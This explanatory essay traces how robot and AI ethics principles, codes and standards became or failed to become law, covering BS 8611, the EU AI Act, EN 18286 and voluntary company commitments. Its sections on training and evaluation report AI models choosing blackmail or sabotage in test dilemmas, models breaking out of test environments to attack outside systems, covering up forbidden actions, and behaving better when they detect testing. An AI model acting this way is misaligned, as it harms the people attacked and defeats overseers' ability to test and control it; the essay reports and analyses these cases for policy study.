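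The standard does not prescribe a level for any particular product, so a buyer or regulator has to choose one, perhaps after an ethical risk assessment. A care home, for example, could write "level 3 for residents" into a contract. The highest level isn't necessarily the best for our widower, because a robot that constantly explains itself in fluent speech may seem more like a person.

Under the UK Principles of 2011, a robot's machine nature should be transparent. The five scales improve on this as an engineering specification, but they measure what the robot offers, not whether the user has understood it.

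### Little evidence of use

There is little evidence that anyone outside research uses these three documents. Nobody can be certified as complying with BS 8611. A limited search found no robot certified under IEEE 7001 and no public tender that required any of the three. ISO adopted IEEE 7000 as an international standard in 2022, which gives it more standing but does not show that companies follow it.

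The published applications of BS 8611 are mostly case studies by people close to the drafting. Winfield, van Maris and colleagues (2022), in *Ethical Risk Assessment for Social Robots*, went beyond the imaginary bear and assessed the smart toy Purrble, which shows that the method can be applied to a real product. A more convincing case would be a manufacturer unconnected to the drafters that used BS 8611 and dropped a profitable feature as a result. Companies may do such work in private, as they do with much of their safety analysis, but they would have good reason to publicise it.

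Interest among the public is easier to find. Participants in the workshops for *Who Owns The Robot?* (2025) worried about inappropriate attachment and misuse of data, and called for testing and stronger standards for wellbeing robots. Yet *A Road Map for Responsible Robotics*, in which Moon, Cunha and colleagues summarise the work of more than 30 scholars, still lists indicators of progress and the reporting of irresponsible incidents among the field's urgent gaps. Without either, nobody can compare robots designed with and without an ethical risk assessment.

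### The European Parliament's charter

The European Parliament tried to move directly from ethics to law. On 16 February 2017 it voted by 396 to 123, with 85 abstentions, to ask the European Commission for a directive on civil law rules for robots. The Parliament cannot propose most EU laws itself, but the Commission must give reasons if it turns down such a request. This gave the resolution an advantage over every earlier robot charter, which nobody had been obliged to answer.

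An annex contained a charter on robotics, with a voluntary code of conduct for engineers, a code for research ethics committees, and model "licences" for designers and users. The licences were lists of permissions and duties rather than permits. Users, for example, were permitted to use a robot "without risk or fear of physical or psychological harm". That is broader than ISO 13482, but the Parliament did not specify how to test for fear.

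Fosch Villaronga and Golia found the resolution technically weak. One of its principles was reversibility, meaning users should be able to undo a robot's last action. This works in a text editor, but not when a robot has spilled hot tea on someone. The Parliament also warned that care robots could reduce human contact. Fosch Villaronga and Golia objected that many users were already alone, and that some might prefer to be alone while being fed or washed.

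The most disputed idea was that the most sophisticated robots might be given the legal status of "electronic person", so that they could be held responsible for damage. In its first reply, the Commission concentrated on more ordinary questions. It agreed that uncertainty about liability could hold back robotics, and pointed to its evaluation of the 1985 directive on defective products. It doubted whether the law needed to define a smart autonomous robot, and said that compulsory insurance required careful thought.

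| Request in 2017 | Result by December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Directive on civil law rules for robots | Never proposed; a new product liability directive in 2024 covers software |
| Possible status as electronic persons | Dropped; the Parliament itself called legal personality unnecessary in 2020 |
| Compulsory insurance for robots | No general scheme |
| EU register of advanced robots | No general register of robots |
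| Codes of conduct and model licences | Not adopted as law |

The liability request got furthest. It named a specific legal problem, and a directive already existed that could be amended. The resolution's contribution is still uncertain, because the Commission already had to report on the 1985 directive every five years. The codes had no such route into law, but some of their content reappeared. The designers' licence called for robots to be identifiable as robots, and the EU AI Act requires providers to tell people when they are dealing with an AI system. The Parliament can't take sole credit for this, because the UK Principles had contained much the same idea six years before the resolution.

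*로봇과 인공지능(AI)의 법적ㆍ윤리적 입법방안에 관한 연구* (심, 2019) recommended the resolution's ethical principles as a model for South Korea's robot ethics charter, which the government had still not issued. The resolution's own charter had not become law either.

The new product liability directive applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026 and covers medically recognised damage to psychological health as well as physical injury. A manufacturer may have to pay if a court finds that its defective care robot caused such damage, whether or not it carried out an ethical risk assessment. That gives companies a financial reason to do one, which neither BS 8611 nor the Parliament's charter could provide.

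## 2016 to 2026: what AI principle documents changed

In January 2017, a month before the European Parliament voted for its robot charter, AI researchers met at Asilomar in California and drew up 23 principles for their own field. The Future of Life Institute, which organised the meeting, included only principles that at least 90% of the participants in the final survey supported. The easiest way to get that much support for a principle is to keep it vague. ISO's voting rules also require broad agreement, but a standards committee normally has to produce something a tester can check.

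Principle documents, the AI counterpart of ethics charters, then multiplied. In spring 2019 the European Commission's expert group on AI published seven requirements for trustworthy AI, and 42 countries adopted principles drafted at the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries. Later that year Anna Jobin, Marcello Ienca and Effy Vayena surveyed 84 such documents, most of them issued after 2016. Transparency appeared in 73, and fairness, avoiding harm, responsibility and privacy were also common, but no principle appeared in all 84. The drafters often meant different things by the same word, and they disagreed about who should act on the principles.

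### The comparison with medicine

Medical ethics also rests on a handful of broad principles, and doctors largely follow them. Brent Mittelstadt, an ethicist at the University of Oxford, argued in a 2019 article that they do so because medicine has four things that AI development lacked. The table lists these four things, with an estimate of what AI has gained since.

| | In medicine | In AI by December 2026 |
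|---|---|---|
| Shared aims | Doctor and patient both want the patient to get better | Little change |
| Professional norms | A long tradition, which students learn with the job | Codes exist, but many developers don't know them |
| Proven methods | Ethics committees, consent procedures, precedents | Some methods, with little proof that they work |
| Accountability | Doctors can lose their licence or face a lawsuit | Binding laws for companies in the EU and South Korea, but no licence for developers |

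Mittelstadt thought principles could be useful, but that they depend on the institutions around them. AI has gained most in accountability, though the new laws mainly bind companies, and no professional body can bar a careless programmer from practising. Aims have hardly converged. For example, a company that earns more when people spend longer with its chatbot has the same conflict of interest as the maker of an endearing care robot.

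### Reading a code of ethics

Professional norms are the easiest of these to study because computing has had a code of ethics for decades. The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), a society for computing professionals, adopted one in 1972 and revised it in 2018. *Does ACM's Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?* (McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill, 2018) tested whether reading the code affects what developers say they would do.

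They recruited 63 software engineering students and 105 American professionals with at least five years' experience. Each participant imagined starting work as lead developer at a fictional company. About half learned only that the company's culture was built on strong ethical standards. The others learned that it was built on the ACM code, and saw a short version with a link to the full text. Everyone then considered 11 situations and, for each, chose one of two actions or "unsure". In one situation, which resembled the Volkswagen emissions scandal, they decided whether to write software that cheats on a test.

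The code made no significant difference in any of the 11 situations, for students or professionals. In the emissions case, 21 of the 49 professionals who had seen the code would have written the cheating software, compared with 21 of the 56 who had not.

The study was too small to rule out a modest effect. If the code had reduced the share of professionals willing to cheat from 40% to 30%, a study with about 50 people in each group would have missed the change roughly four times in five. The control group had also heard about strong ethical standards, so the experiment measured only what the code added to a general reminder. It also could not test whether a code gives employees grounds for refusing an order, which is one of its main uses. Several earlier experiments in other fields found that people made fewer unethical decisions when they had a code, while others found no effect.

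Students who recognised the Volkswagen story did answer differently. None of the 19 would have written the software, but 12 of the other 44 would have. Students who follow the news may differ in other ways, so this is only a hint that a story about a company paying billions works better than a list of principles. The code was also less well known than a professional norm should be, since only 39 of the 105 professionals had known that the ACM had one. In NC State's press release (2018), Emerson Murphy-Hill, one of the researchers, called an up-to-date code "an admirable thing" and asked what else the profession could do.

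### Commitments to the White House

A company can do more to carry out a principle than a single developer can, because it can assign staff and money to it. In 2023 the White House obtained eight voluntary commitments from 15 AI companies, and Apple joined in July 2024. The commitments covered testing models before release, sharing information about risks, protecting models from theft, rewarding outsiders who report flaws, marking AI-generated content, public reporting, research on risks to society, and work on problems such as climate change. There were no penalties for breaking the commitments, and nobody had the job of checking whether companies kept them.

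In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) split the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions and searched for answers in what the companies had published by the end of 2024. Two researchers independently scored every company on every question. They agreed 76% of the time, and the whole team settled the disagreements.

Vague wording was a major cause of the disagreements. For example, the companies had promised to empower their "trust and safety teams", the staff who deal with abuse of a product. The White House had not set a test of compliance, so Wang and colleagues had to write one. They gave a company the point if it identified such a team and documented that the team had adequate resources or the authority to act. Only Google and Inflection got the point.

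| Company | Signed | Score |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | July 2023 | 83% |
| Anthropic | July 2023 | 80% |
| Google | July 2023 | 77% |
| Microsoft | July 2023 | 73% |
| Amazon, Meta | July 2023 | 67% |
| IBM | September 2023 | 53% |
| Nvidia, Salesforce | September 2023 | 50% |
| Cohere | September 2023 | 43% |
| Inflection | July 2023 | 37% |
| Adobe, Palantir, Scale AI, Stability AI | September 2023 | 37% |
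| Apple | July 2024 | 13% |

The average was 53%. Companies did best on marking AI-generated audio and images, but many of them got full marks only because they made no models of that kind. Every company reported what its models could do, which is also good advertising. They did worst on protecting model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model and that a thief could copy. Eleven of the 16 scored zero, and the average was 17%. (The study also gives this average as 22.9%, but only the lower figure fits its scores for individual companies.)

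The scores measure published evidence, so a company with excellent security that publishes nothing about it scores zero. Companies can reasonably keep some security details secret, though for each of the three security questions at least one company published some evidence. Secrecy is a poor excuse for the 34% average on rewarding outsiders who find flaws, because a reward can't attract reports if nobody knows about it. The scoring could also be generous. Meta got the point for protecting children because it works with two child protection organisations, even though encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of some abuse.

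It is harder to tell whether the commitments changed anything, because the study has no scores from before July 2023. OpenAI had already published an account of outside experts testing GPT-4 for dangers in March 2023. Wang and colleagues suspect that the first companies to sign scored higher because the commitments fitted how they already worked. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI safety, is the best candidate for a real effect. The companies had promised to set up or join a forum for sharing information, and four of them founded it in the same month. But they had probably been planning it while they negotiated the commitments.

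The wording of the July 2023 version also left a large gap, because the commitments applied only to models more powerful than any the industry had yet released. A company that stayed slightly behind its competitors could keep releasing models that the commitments didn't cover. The September version instead compared each new model with the company's own best one.

Wang and colleagues recommend that future commitments state a specific goal and the evidence that would show a company has met it, and that companies publish a report after six months. Those additions would make commitments much closer to standards. Their evidence is now nearly two years old, and some companies will have published more since.

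### Definitions that became law

Principle documents have had more success with legislators. The OECD's 2019 principles came with a definition of an AI system. The European Commission's 2021 proposal for an AI law used a different definition, which relied on a list of programming techniques. The EU dropped that list, and the AI Act it passed in 2024 largely follows the OECD's revised wording.

South Korea's *Framework Act on the Development of Artificial Intelligence and Establishment of Trust* (2025), in CSET's translation, similarly defines an AI system as one that infers results such as predictions, recommendations and decisions that affect real and virtual environments, for a given objective and with varying autonomy and adaptability. Each element has a close counterpart in the OECD's 2019 text or its 2023 revision.

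This is better evidence of influence than any robot ethics charter left, because the wording can be traced and helps decide which products the law covers. Regulators need a definition before they can do anything else, though it doesn't make any product safer. If two countries share a definition, a company selling in both can do most of the legal analysis once.

Some of the seven requirements from the EU's expert group also reappeared in law. For high-risk systems, the AI Act has binding articles on human oversight, transparency, data governance and robustness, all subjects the group had listed. Legislators might well have covered these anyway, since product law had dealt with similar subjects for decades. The well-being of society and the environment, another of the seven, was left mostly to voluntary codes. The requirements that became binding were generally those that someone could imagine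 testing.

### South Korea's second attempt

South Korea never enacted the robot ethics charter it drafted in 2007, but it did publish AI ethics standards in 2020. Its AI law took effect on 22 January 2026 and singles out "high-impact" AI in ten named areas, including medical devices, transport, hiring and loans. Seven months later the government replaced the 2020 standards with three core values (human dignity, the public good and sustainability) and seven principles, including privacy, accountability and safety. As Money Today's *Government finalizes AI ethics principles* reported, these are based on Article 27 of the AI law, and the science ministry took 153 comments on them from industry, civil society, academics and the public.

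The revision took about nine months. The robot charter had stalled over whether robots can have morals. The new principles avoid that problem by giving duties to the companies that provide AI and the people who use it. For example, users should not accept an AI system's results uncritically.

The government describes the principles as non-binding. At a seminar on the draft, covered in Money Today's *Draft of AI Ethics Principles Released*, a ministry official said that further regulation would be unnecessary if companies followed the principles properly. But a member of parliament at the same event promised monitoring and supporting legislation. Kakao's head of AI safety objected to a clause on disclosing training data because it might influence a later law, which suggests the company expected the principles to have some effect even though they were non-binding.

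The ministry plans explanatory guides, teaching materials and self-checklists for companies in different sectors. Companies that fill in a checklist at least have to answer specific questions. But they assess their own answers, and the news reports mention no inspections or consequences for a bad result. The checklists' effect will depend on whether public buyers or regulators ask to see them.

The binding law has gaps that principles can't fill. At a Seoul workshop in November 2025, which Choi describes in *Shaping AI*, Yeo-kyung Chang of the Digital Justice Network objected that the law does not explicitly ban emotion recognition and exempts AI for national defence. Another speaker, Yubeen Kwon, discussed Iruda, a Korean chatbot whose maker had used private messages from a dating advice service and withdrew it after complaints about privacy and hate speech. In Kwon's account, ethical guidelines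 helped make a later version acceptable, along with changes in technology and pressure from the market, regulators and users.

### Training a model on its principles

Developers can come fairly close to installing written principles in a language model by training it on the text, which nobody could do with an ethics charter and a robot arm.

According to RLHF Book's *An Introduction to Character Training*, the AI company Anthropic aimed in 2021 to make its first assistant helpful, honest and harmless. Its main training paper a year later covered only helpfulness and harmlessness and left honesty to other techniques. In December 2022 Anthropic introduced a training method that used a written list of principles, called a constitution.

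Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, studied how well such training works. They used fictional dilemmas in which Anthropic's model Claude could blackmail an engineer, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime. An older model, Claude Sonnet 4, took the harmful option in 22% of cases on average. The researchers then gave it different kinds of extra training. (A token is a word or part of a word.)

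| Extra training | Amount of text | Harmful choices |
|---|---|---|
| None | | 22% |
| Examples of an AI behaving well in similar dilemmas | 30 million tokens | 15% |
| The same kind of examples, with better reasoning about ethics | About 30 million tokens | About 3% |
| More of these | About 85 million tokens | About 1% |
| Advice to people who face a dilemma themselves | 3 million tokens | About 1% |

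The last row is surprising because the training carried over to situations where the model had to act, even though the AI in those examples only talks to someone facing a dilemma. Training on these examples also led to better results on a broader set of automated checks than training on dilemmas like those in the test.

To produce the advice, a model first drafted an answer under a general instruction to follow the constitution. It then reread the conversation alongside the relevant section and revised the answer to match that section. Without the revision step, the rate of harmful choices was 19%, hardly better than with no extra training. The developers in McNamara's study had also received a code and a general instruction, and nobody had checked their answers against each clause of the code. People and language models learn very differently, but in both studies a general instruction to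 follow the principles had little effect.

The team also trained models on documents about the constitution and on stories about AIs that behave well. In a separate comparison, this reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. That is a large improvement, but a robot whose protective stop failed about 19% of the time would not be certified.

Developers can also test what would have happened without a document, which nobody could do for robots, by training two copies of a model in the same way except for the text. *Model Spec Midtraining* (Li, Wichers and colleagues, 2026) reports roughly this experiment, using documents about a model's written specification. Two models with identical later training could end up with different values, depending on which specification the documents described. Experiments therefore show that this kind of principle document can affect behaviour.

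It is less certain how far the effect extends. Anthropic trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 on dilemmas like those in the test, and the model almost never used blackmail. But in very different situations it still misbehaved much more often than later models. Kutasov and colleagues warn that this kind of training can hide a problem from the test without solving it. Volkswagen's engineers did this deliberately when they programmed diesel cars to run full emissions controls only during tests.

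In *Interpretability team priorities update*, written in December 2026 on behalf of an Anthropic team that studies the inner workings of models, Lindsey (2026) judged that alignment training often generalizes poorly. Efforts to shape Claude's character often changed its behaviour only in narrow contexts. The May experiments showed that some methods carry over better than others, which is consistent with Lindsey's account, but that account suggests the good results in May were not typical. Lindsey also mentions real incidents, including attacks on outside computer systems and attempts to cover up forbidden actions.

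Checking whether a model follows its principles is getting harder. Newer models can solve more problems without writing out their reasoning, so a tester who reads the output may see an acceptable answer but not the reason for it. Lindsey's team is therefore working on ways to inspect a model's internal activity directly.

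## 2019 to 2026: technical standards for AI

An outsider can check how a company manages its AI work much more easily than they can predict what a model will do in an unfamiliar situation. That is probably why the best-known AI standard covers how companies manage AI, while Europe's standards for AI systems themselves are running late.

In August 2019, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published a plan for American work on AI standards. NIST wanted the standards to cover trustworthiness but was unsure whether there was enough science to write such requirements. ISO had faced the same problem with care robots in 2014, when it had no reliable data on pain.

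### Certifying the company

ISO and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) run a joint committee on AI. Some of its documents define terms, and others describe test methods. ISO/IEC TS 4213 (2022), for example, explains how to measure the performance of systems that sort things into classes. A tester who follows it can report that a system catches 94% of faulty welds, but the document doesn't set a minimum acceptable rate.

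ISO/IEC 42001, published in December 2023, is a management-system standard, so its requirements apply to an organisation's procedures. Managers must adopt an AI policy and assign responsibilities. The organisation must assess the risks of its AI systems and their effects on individuals and society. It then reviews 38 controls, on subjects such as data, suppliers and information for users, and justifies any it leaves out. It must also audit itself and correct the faults it finds. An outside certifier checks this work, normally issues a certificate for three years, and returns every year.

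Suppose a company sells software that ranks job applicants, and its own rules require staff to test every release for differences in how it ranks men and women. An auditor can pick a few releases and ask for the test records. But the company chose the test and decided how large a difference to accept, so software that treats women badly could still pass the audit. By contrast, a robot arm that doesn't stop when someone presses the emergency stop fails ISO 10218, however good its maker's records are.

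The EU AI Act also requires providers of high-risk AI to have a quality management system. The European Commission told the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, that it had assessed ISO/IEC 42001 for this purpose and found it unsuitable, partly because the standard defines risk differently. ISO/IEC 42001 uses the general management definition, the effect of uncertainty, which companies usually apply to their own objectives. The Act defines risk as the probability of harm combined with its severity, much as machinery safety does. If hiring software wrongly rejects 300 applicants and none of them finds out, the company may still meet its objectives even though the applicants have lost a chance of a job. The difference is smaller in practice because ISO/IEC 42001 does require companies to assess effects on individuals, although each company decides how much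 those effects count.

### The European programme

The AI Act works much like machinery law. It sets broad requirements for high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring or lending, and leaves the detail to harmonised standards. Most providers will assess their own systems. Providers of certain biometric systems may do so only if they have followed harmonised standards or similar official specifications. Otherwise, an outside body must assess the system. Makers of devices that detect people near a machine have the same incentive to follow harmonised standards.

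The European Commission asked two European standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, to write the standards. JTC 21, a joint committee the two bodies had set up in June 2021, took on the drafting. The Commission's *General FAQ* lists ten subjects for the standards: risk management, data, logging, transparency, human oversight, accuracy, robustness, cybersecurity, quality management and conformity assessment. Logging resembles the black box that EURON recommended for robots in 2006, but this time it is a legal duty.

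The drafting took much longer than planned. The table combines dates from official documents and European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing last updated in October 2026.

| Date | Standards | Law |
|---|---|---|
| May 2023 | Commission requests standards by April 2025 | |
| July 2024 | | EU publishes the AI Act |
| February 2025 | Commission reviews all the drafts | First bans apply |
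| June 2025 | Commission extends the deadline to August 2025 | |
| August 2025 | CEN and CENELEC miss the new deadline | Duties for general-purpose models apply |
| July 2026 | CEN and CENELEC publish the first standard, EN 18286 | Amending law postpones the high-risk rules |
| 2 August 2026 | | Most other rules apply; Commission can enforce those for general-purpose models |
| 14 October 2026 | EN 18286 becomes a harmonised standard | |
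| 2 December 2026 | | New bans apply, on AI that makes child abuse material or intimate images without consent |
| 2 December 2027 | | Rules for stand-alone high-risk systems apply |
| 2 August 2028 | | Rules for high-risk AI in regulated products apply |

About a dozen Commission officials reviewed the drafts in February 2025 and found problems with how detailed the technical requirements were, how the standards fitted together, and what each one covered. In October 2025, CEN and CENELEC adopted an "exceptional package of measures" to speed up the work, according to their *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025).

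EN 18286 is the only standard for the EU AI Act with legal effect so far. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) describes it as a standard for the quality management systems of organisations that provide AI. Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* says it took legal effect on 14 October 2026, after the Commission published a reference to it. The other standards were still in development that month.

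Under the Commission's checklist for judging such standards, tests should be reproducible, and requirements should concern the product's design and properties, not the company's competence or resources. EN 18286 is mostly about the company, because the Act requires a quality management system and the standard explains what one should contain. It is the only harmonised AI standard, and it does not specify how accurate a product has to be.

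The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), signed on 8 July, postponed the rules for stand-alone high-risk systems by 16 months from their original date of 2 August 2026. Its recitals list the late standards among the reasons, along with late preparations by national authorities. By contrast, the new machinery regulation will apply in January 2027 whether or not its standards are ready.

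Under this arrangement, a company that doesn't want the rules benefits when the standards committee is slow, and companies sit on that committee. The argument for the arrangement is that providers faced duties nobody had explained, and a small company can't easily work out alone what "appropriate" accuracy means. The risk of further delay is lower now because, as White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* explains, the new timeline is fixed. The rules will apply in December 2027 even if the standards are late again, unless legislators change the law again.

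### A force limit and an accuracy requirement

The 2016 contact limits for robots can be judged by four features: they apply to a measurable quantity, a technician can repeat the test, researchers have linked the quantity to harm, and a robot that fails can in some cases be kept off the market or out of use. There is little doubt that the 140 N limit for clamping the chest is measurable and repeatable, but its link to harm and its power to block a product are weaker.

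The AI Act's accuracy requirement is a useful comparison because accuracy seems easy to express as a number. Article 15 requires "an appropriate level of accuracy", and providers must declare the level and the metrics in the instructions for use. The standard meant to explain this in more detail is unfinished. The table applies the requirement to the hiring software.

| | Clamping force on the chest | Accuracy of hiring software |
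|---|---|---|
| Measurable quantity | Force in newtons | Several possible measures; the provider chooses |
| Repeatable test | Yes, with a spring and a force sensor | Possible, but no required set of applications |
| Known link to harm | Yes, from tests on people, though the first figure was too high | Partial; depends on who suffers the errors |
| Failure blocks sale or use | Sometimes; a buyer can refuse the installation | An authority could object from December 2027, but there is no figure to fail |

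The choice of measure matters because the usual one, accuracy, can rank a useless program above a useful one. Suppose 1,000 people apply for jobs and 100 of them are suitable. A program that rejects everybody is right about 900 people, so it is 90% accurate. A second program accepts 80 of the suitable applicants and 90 unsuitable ones. It is right about 890 people, so it is 89% accurate.

Overall accuracy can also hide unequal treatment. If 80 of the suitable applicants are men and 20 are women, the second program might find 72 of the men and 8 of the women. That is 90% of the suitable men and 40% of the suitable women, but the program's overall accuracy would still be 89%.

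A committee could write a stricter rule, such as requiring software to find at least 80% of suitable applicants in each group, and this program would fail it. But testers would need applications already labeled as suitable or unsuitable. If those labels came from past hiring decisions, the test would mostly measure agreement with past recruiters, including their prejudices, whereas a force sensor's readings don't depend on anyone's past judgments. Choosing 80% would also mean deciding how much unfairness the law tolerates, which is hard to call a technical decision.

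Robustness, another of the ten subjects, can be measured, but a number alone isn't enough. Researchers often test image recognition by letting an attacker change every pixel slightly, commonly by up to 8 steps on a scale of 255, and reporting how many images the system still gets right. The result depends on how good the attacker is. In 2018 Anish Athalye, Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner examined nine recently published defences and, with their own attacks, defeated six completely and one partly. The limit also has little to do with how people get hurt. A delivery robot's camera is more likely to fail because of mud or low sun, either of which can change pixels by far more than 8 steps.

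Some of the ten subjects would be easier. A tester can cause a fault and check whether the system logged it. For human oversight, a test team could measure how long an operator needs to notice an error and stop the system, as people could do for robots under Murphy and Woods's third law. Researchers would still have to find out how many seconds are too many, and the answer would differ between a loan application and a hospital machine.

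### General-purpose models

A separate part of the Act covers general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, and it does set a numerical threshold. The law presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. Developers can calculate this figure fairly well, but it is only loosely linked to harm, since a better training method can produce an equally dangerous model with less computing. Crossing the threshold brings extra duties, including risk assessment and incident reporting, but doesn't block the model.

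As of October 2026 the Commission had not requested any standards for these models. Instead, it points developers to a code of practice, published in July 2025, with chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft signed it, and Meta refused. The Commission regards the code as comparable to a harmonised standard, but signing it does not give a presumption of conformity.

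The code is more specific than the voluntary commitments American companies had made to the White House. For example, a developer has five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach involving its model, and anyone with the relevant emails can check whether it met that deadline. But the code leaves the main question, how much risk is acceptable, to signatories, who define their own levels in advance and then judge their models against them. ISO 13482 similarly has the maker choose and justify a value for contact forces.

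Other parts concern the developer's organisation. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), a report on one of the code's commitments, covers three measures. Developers must allocate four kinds of responsibility for risk (oversight, ownership, support and monitoring, and assurance), provide enough staff, money and computing power, and promote "a healthy risk culture". The report includes a detailed checklist for the allocation. An inspector can confirm that somebody has each job, but would find it hard to measure whether the culture is healthy.

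The Commission has been able to enforce these rules since 2 August 2026, with fines of up to 3% of a developer's yearly sales. The first case may come from accidents during testing. In July, OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Anthropic disclosed the same month that its model Claude had reached the internet during tests and attacked three organisations. The Commission asked both companies for information in October, which Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) called the first test of enforcement.

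On 4 December Bloomberg reported that formal investigations could open that month or in January (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). The Commission said only that it was assessing the replies. Lawyers dispute whether the Act applies (Constantin, 2026, *'AI must remain under human direction'*). It exempts research, and both companies' models were in testing. People familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the incidents could still count as a failure of risk assessment.

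If the Commission opens a case, it will have to argue about what counts as an adequate risk assessment, because there is no standard to compare the companies' work with. Part of the problem would have been easy to standardise. Before each test, a technician can try to connect to the internet from inside a network that should be isolated. This is roughly like checking the interlock on a robot's fence. The check would have a clear result, and a failure could stop the test from starting, though it would not show whether a model is safe.

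### Model evaluations as accepted tests

Developers and outside testers already run many evaluations, which measure what a model can do or how often it misbehaves. Some of these could in principle become tests in a standard. A tester can put the same question to a model a million times, which is a big advantage over robot tests that need volunteers to measure pain.

The number of trials limits what a clean result proves. If a model passes $n$ independent trials without a failure, its true failure rate $p$ is, with 95% confidence, no higher than the value that solves

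$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

To show that a system fails less than once in a thousand trials, testers need about 3,000 trials without a failure. To show a rate below one in a million, they need 3 million. Running that many trials is practical for short questions but much harder for tasks that take an agent hours. Even one in a million may not be low enough, because a service that handles 100 million requests a day would still fail about 100 times a day.

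The calculation also assumes that the trials resemble real use. Developers may train on a published test, deliberately or by accident, and a model trained that way may still misbehave elsewhere, as Kutasov and colleagues found. A standard could publish the method while a testing body keeps the questions private and replaces them regularly. It is harder to stop a model from noticing that it is being tested and behaving better as a result, a problem that does not arise when a robot arm is tested with a force gauge.

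Tests of dangerous abilities are hard to repeat for another reason. Suppose a model has a 20% chance of breaking into a practice system on each attempt. If the attempts are independent, it has an 89% chance of succeeding at least once in ten. Two laboratories testing the same model could honestly report different figures, one giving 20% and the other 89%. Better tools or instructions would raise both. A standard would have to fix the number of attempts, the tools and the budget, and the result would still be only a lower bound on what a determined attacker could achieve.

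The link between test scores and harm is the weakest part. Robot researchers could measure pain directly, but AI researchers can't let a model attack a real power grid to learn what a 60% score on hacking tasks means. They can test it on realistic copies of a network, or compare how well beginners do with and without its help. Such studies would turn a score into a rough estimate of danger. Until there are more of them, any pass mark would be partly arbitrary, as some of ISO's first force limits were, but researchers could test and correct it.

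If a model failed an evaluation, a regulator could restrict its use instead of banning it from the market. For example, the regulator could bar the model from running unsupervised on the open internet until it passed tests of how it behaves there, much as South Korea keeps the MobED Pro off pedestrian crossings. This approach would suit evaluations that measure one ability fairly well but provide little information about others.

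### Objections to private standards for AI

Committees writing robot standards make a moral judgement when they choose a percentile on a pain scale, but most of their work is about brakes and sensors. AI standards involve such judgements much more often. The legal scholars Michael Veale and Frederik Zuiderveen Borgesius analysed the draft Act in 2021 and argued that much of the real rule-making would take place in the standards bodies, which are private and have little experience with fundamental rights. The European Ombudsman's *Ombudswoman opens inquiry concerning the development of EU standards for artificial intelligence* notes that these bodies will have to make "broader discretionary choices" about protecting such rights.

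The Commission answers that it reviews each standard before giving it legal effect, and that the European Parliament and member states can object afterwards. It has used this power to reject ISO/IEC 42001. But it told the Ombudsman that it may not interfere with a standard's technical content as long as the content matches the law. The law only requires accuracy to be appropriate, so a rule to find 60% of suitable women and a rule to find 90% could both match it. The committee might leave the figure blank, but that would be worse, because the company selling the software would then choose it. If a figure decides who gets a fair chance at a job, legislators should set it, or at least vote on it, and leave the method of measurement to the committee.

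People also have to pay to read many of the rules. DIN (2026) sold the draft of EN 18286 at prices from 149.80 euros. In its 2024 *Public.Resource.Org* judgment, the EU's Court of Justice held that harmonised standards are part of EU law and that there is an overriding public interest in disclosing them. Sales do pay for the standards bodies' work, as those bodies reply, but public money could pay for it too. The Commission reads the ruling narrowly, arguing that drafts and minutes have no legal effect, so publishing them would harm the standards bodies' commercial interests without the same justification. In an April 2026 letter, *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, the European Ombudsman pointed out that the Court had not decided this question. Citizens can therefore ask for the finished text free of charge, but they may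 not be able to find out who wanted which clause.

Corporate Europe Observatory, a campaign group, complained to the Ombudsman that a few large companies dominate AI standard-setting, which is hard to verify. The Commission cited a 2025 questionnaire showing that civil society, public authorities, academics and independent experts make up more than half of the experts in JTC 21. But the Commission has no official statistics, the list of members doesn't give their employers, and the standards bodies' code of conduct limits what participants can reveal about one another's affiliations. The independent experts may also include consultants with corporate clients. Even accurate headcounts would be weak evidence of influence, since a company can pay somebody to work on a draft full time.

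Other groups do have some influence. The small-company association Small Business Standards leads the working group that drafts the standards on risk and quality management. The consumer organisation ANEC contributed to EN 18286 from the start, according to CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act*. ANEC receives an average of 1.37 million euros a year from the EU for all its standards work, from toys to software. The European Ombudsman closed the case on 25 November 2026. It found no maladministration but urged the Commission to press the standards bodies for more openness (*How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability*, 2026). Publishing each expert's employer and paying clients would cost almost nothing and would answer much of the complaint.

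Another objection is that AI changes too quickly for standards. The Commission sent its first request six months after the release of ChatGPT, and three and a half years later it has one harmonised standard. A test written for the models of 2023 might be useless for agents that work for days. Management-system standards age more slowly, mainly because they contain little about the technology. A better remedy is to keep the stable parts, such as how to count failures, in the standard and to put the test items and pass marks in a document that a regulator can update quickly. South Korea did this with its tests for delivery robots, which a ministry can change by notice.

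The most serious objection is that a certificate may reassure people without protecting them. BSI's *BS EN 18286:2026* (2026), a sales page for the British edition, lists the confidence of customers and investors as the first benefit. This has happened in medicine. In 2010 French inspectors found that the company Poly Implant Prothèse had filled breast implants with cheap industrial silicone. A certifier had approved its quality system for years, while the company hid the silicone during audits.

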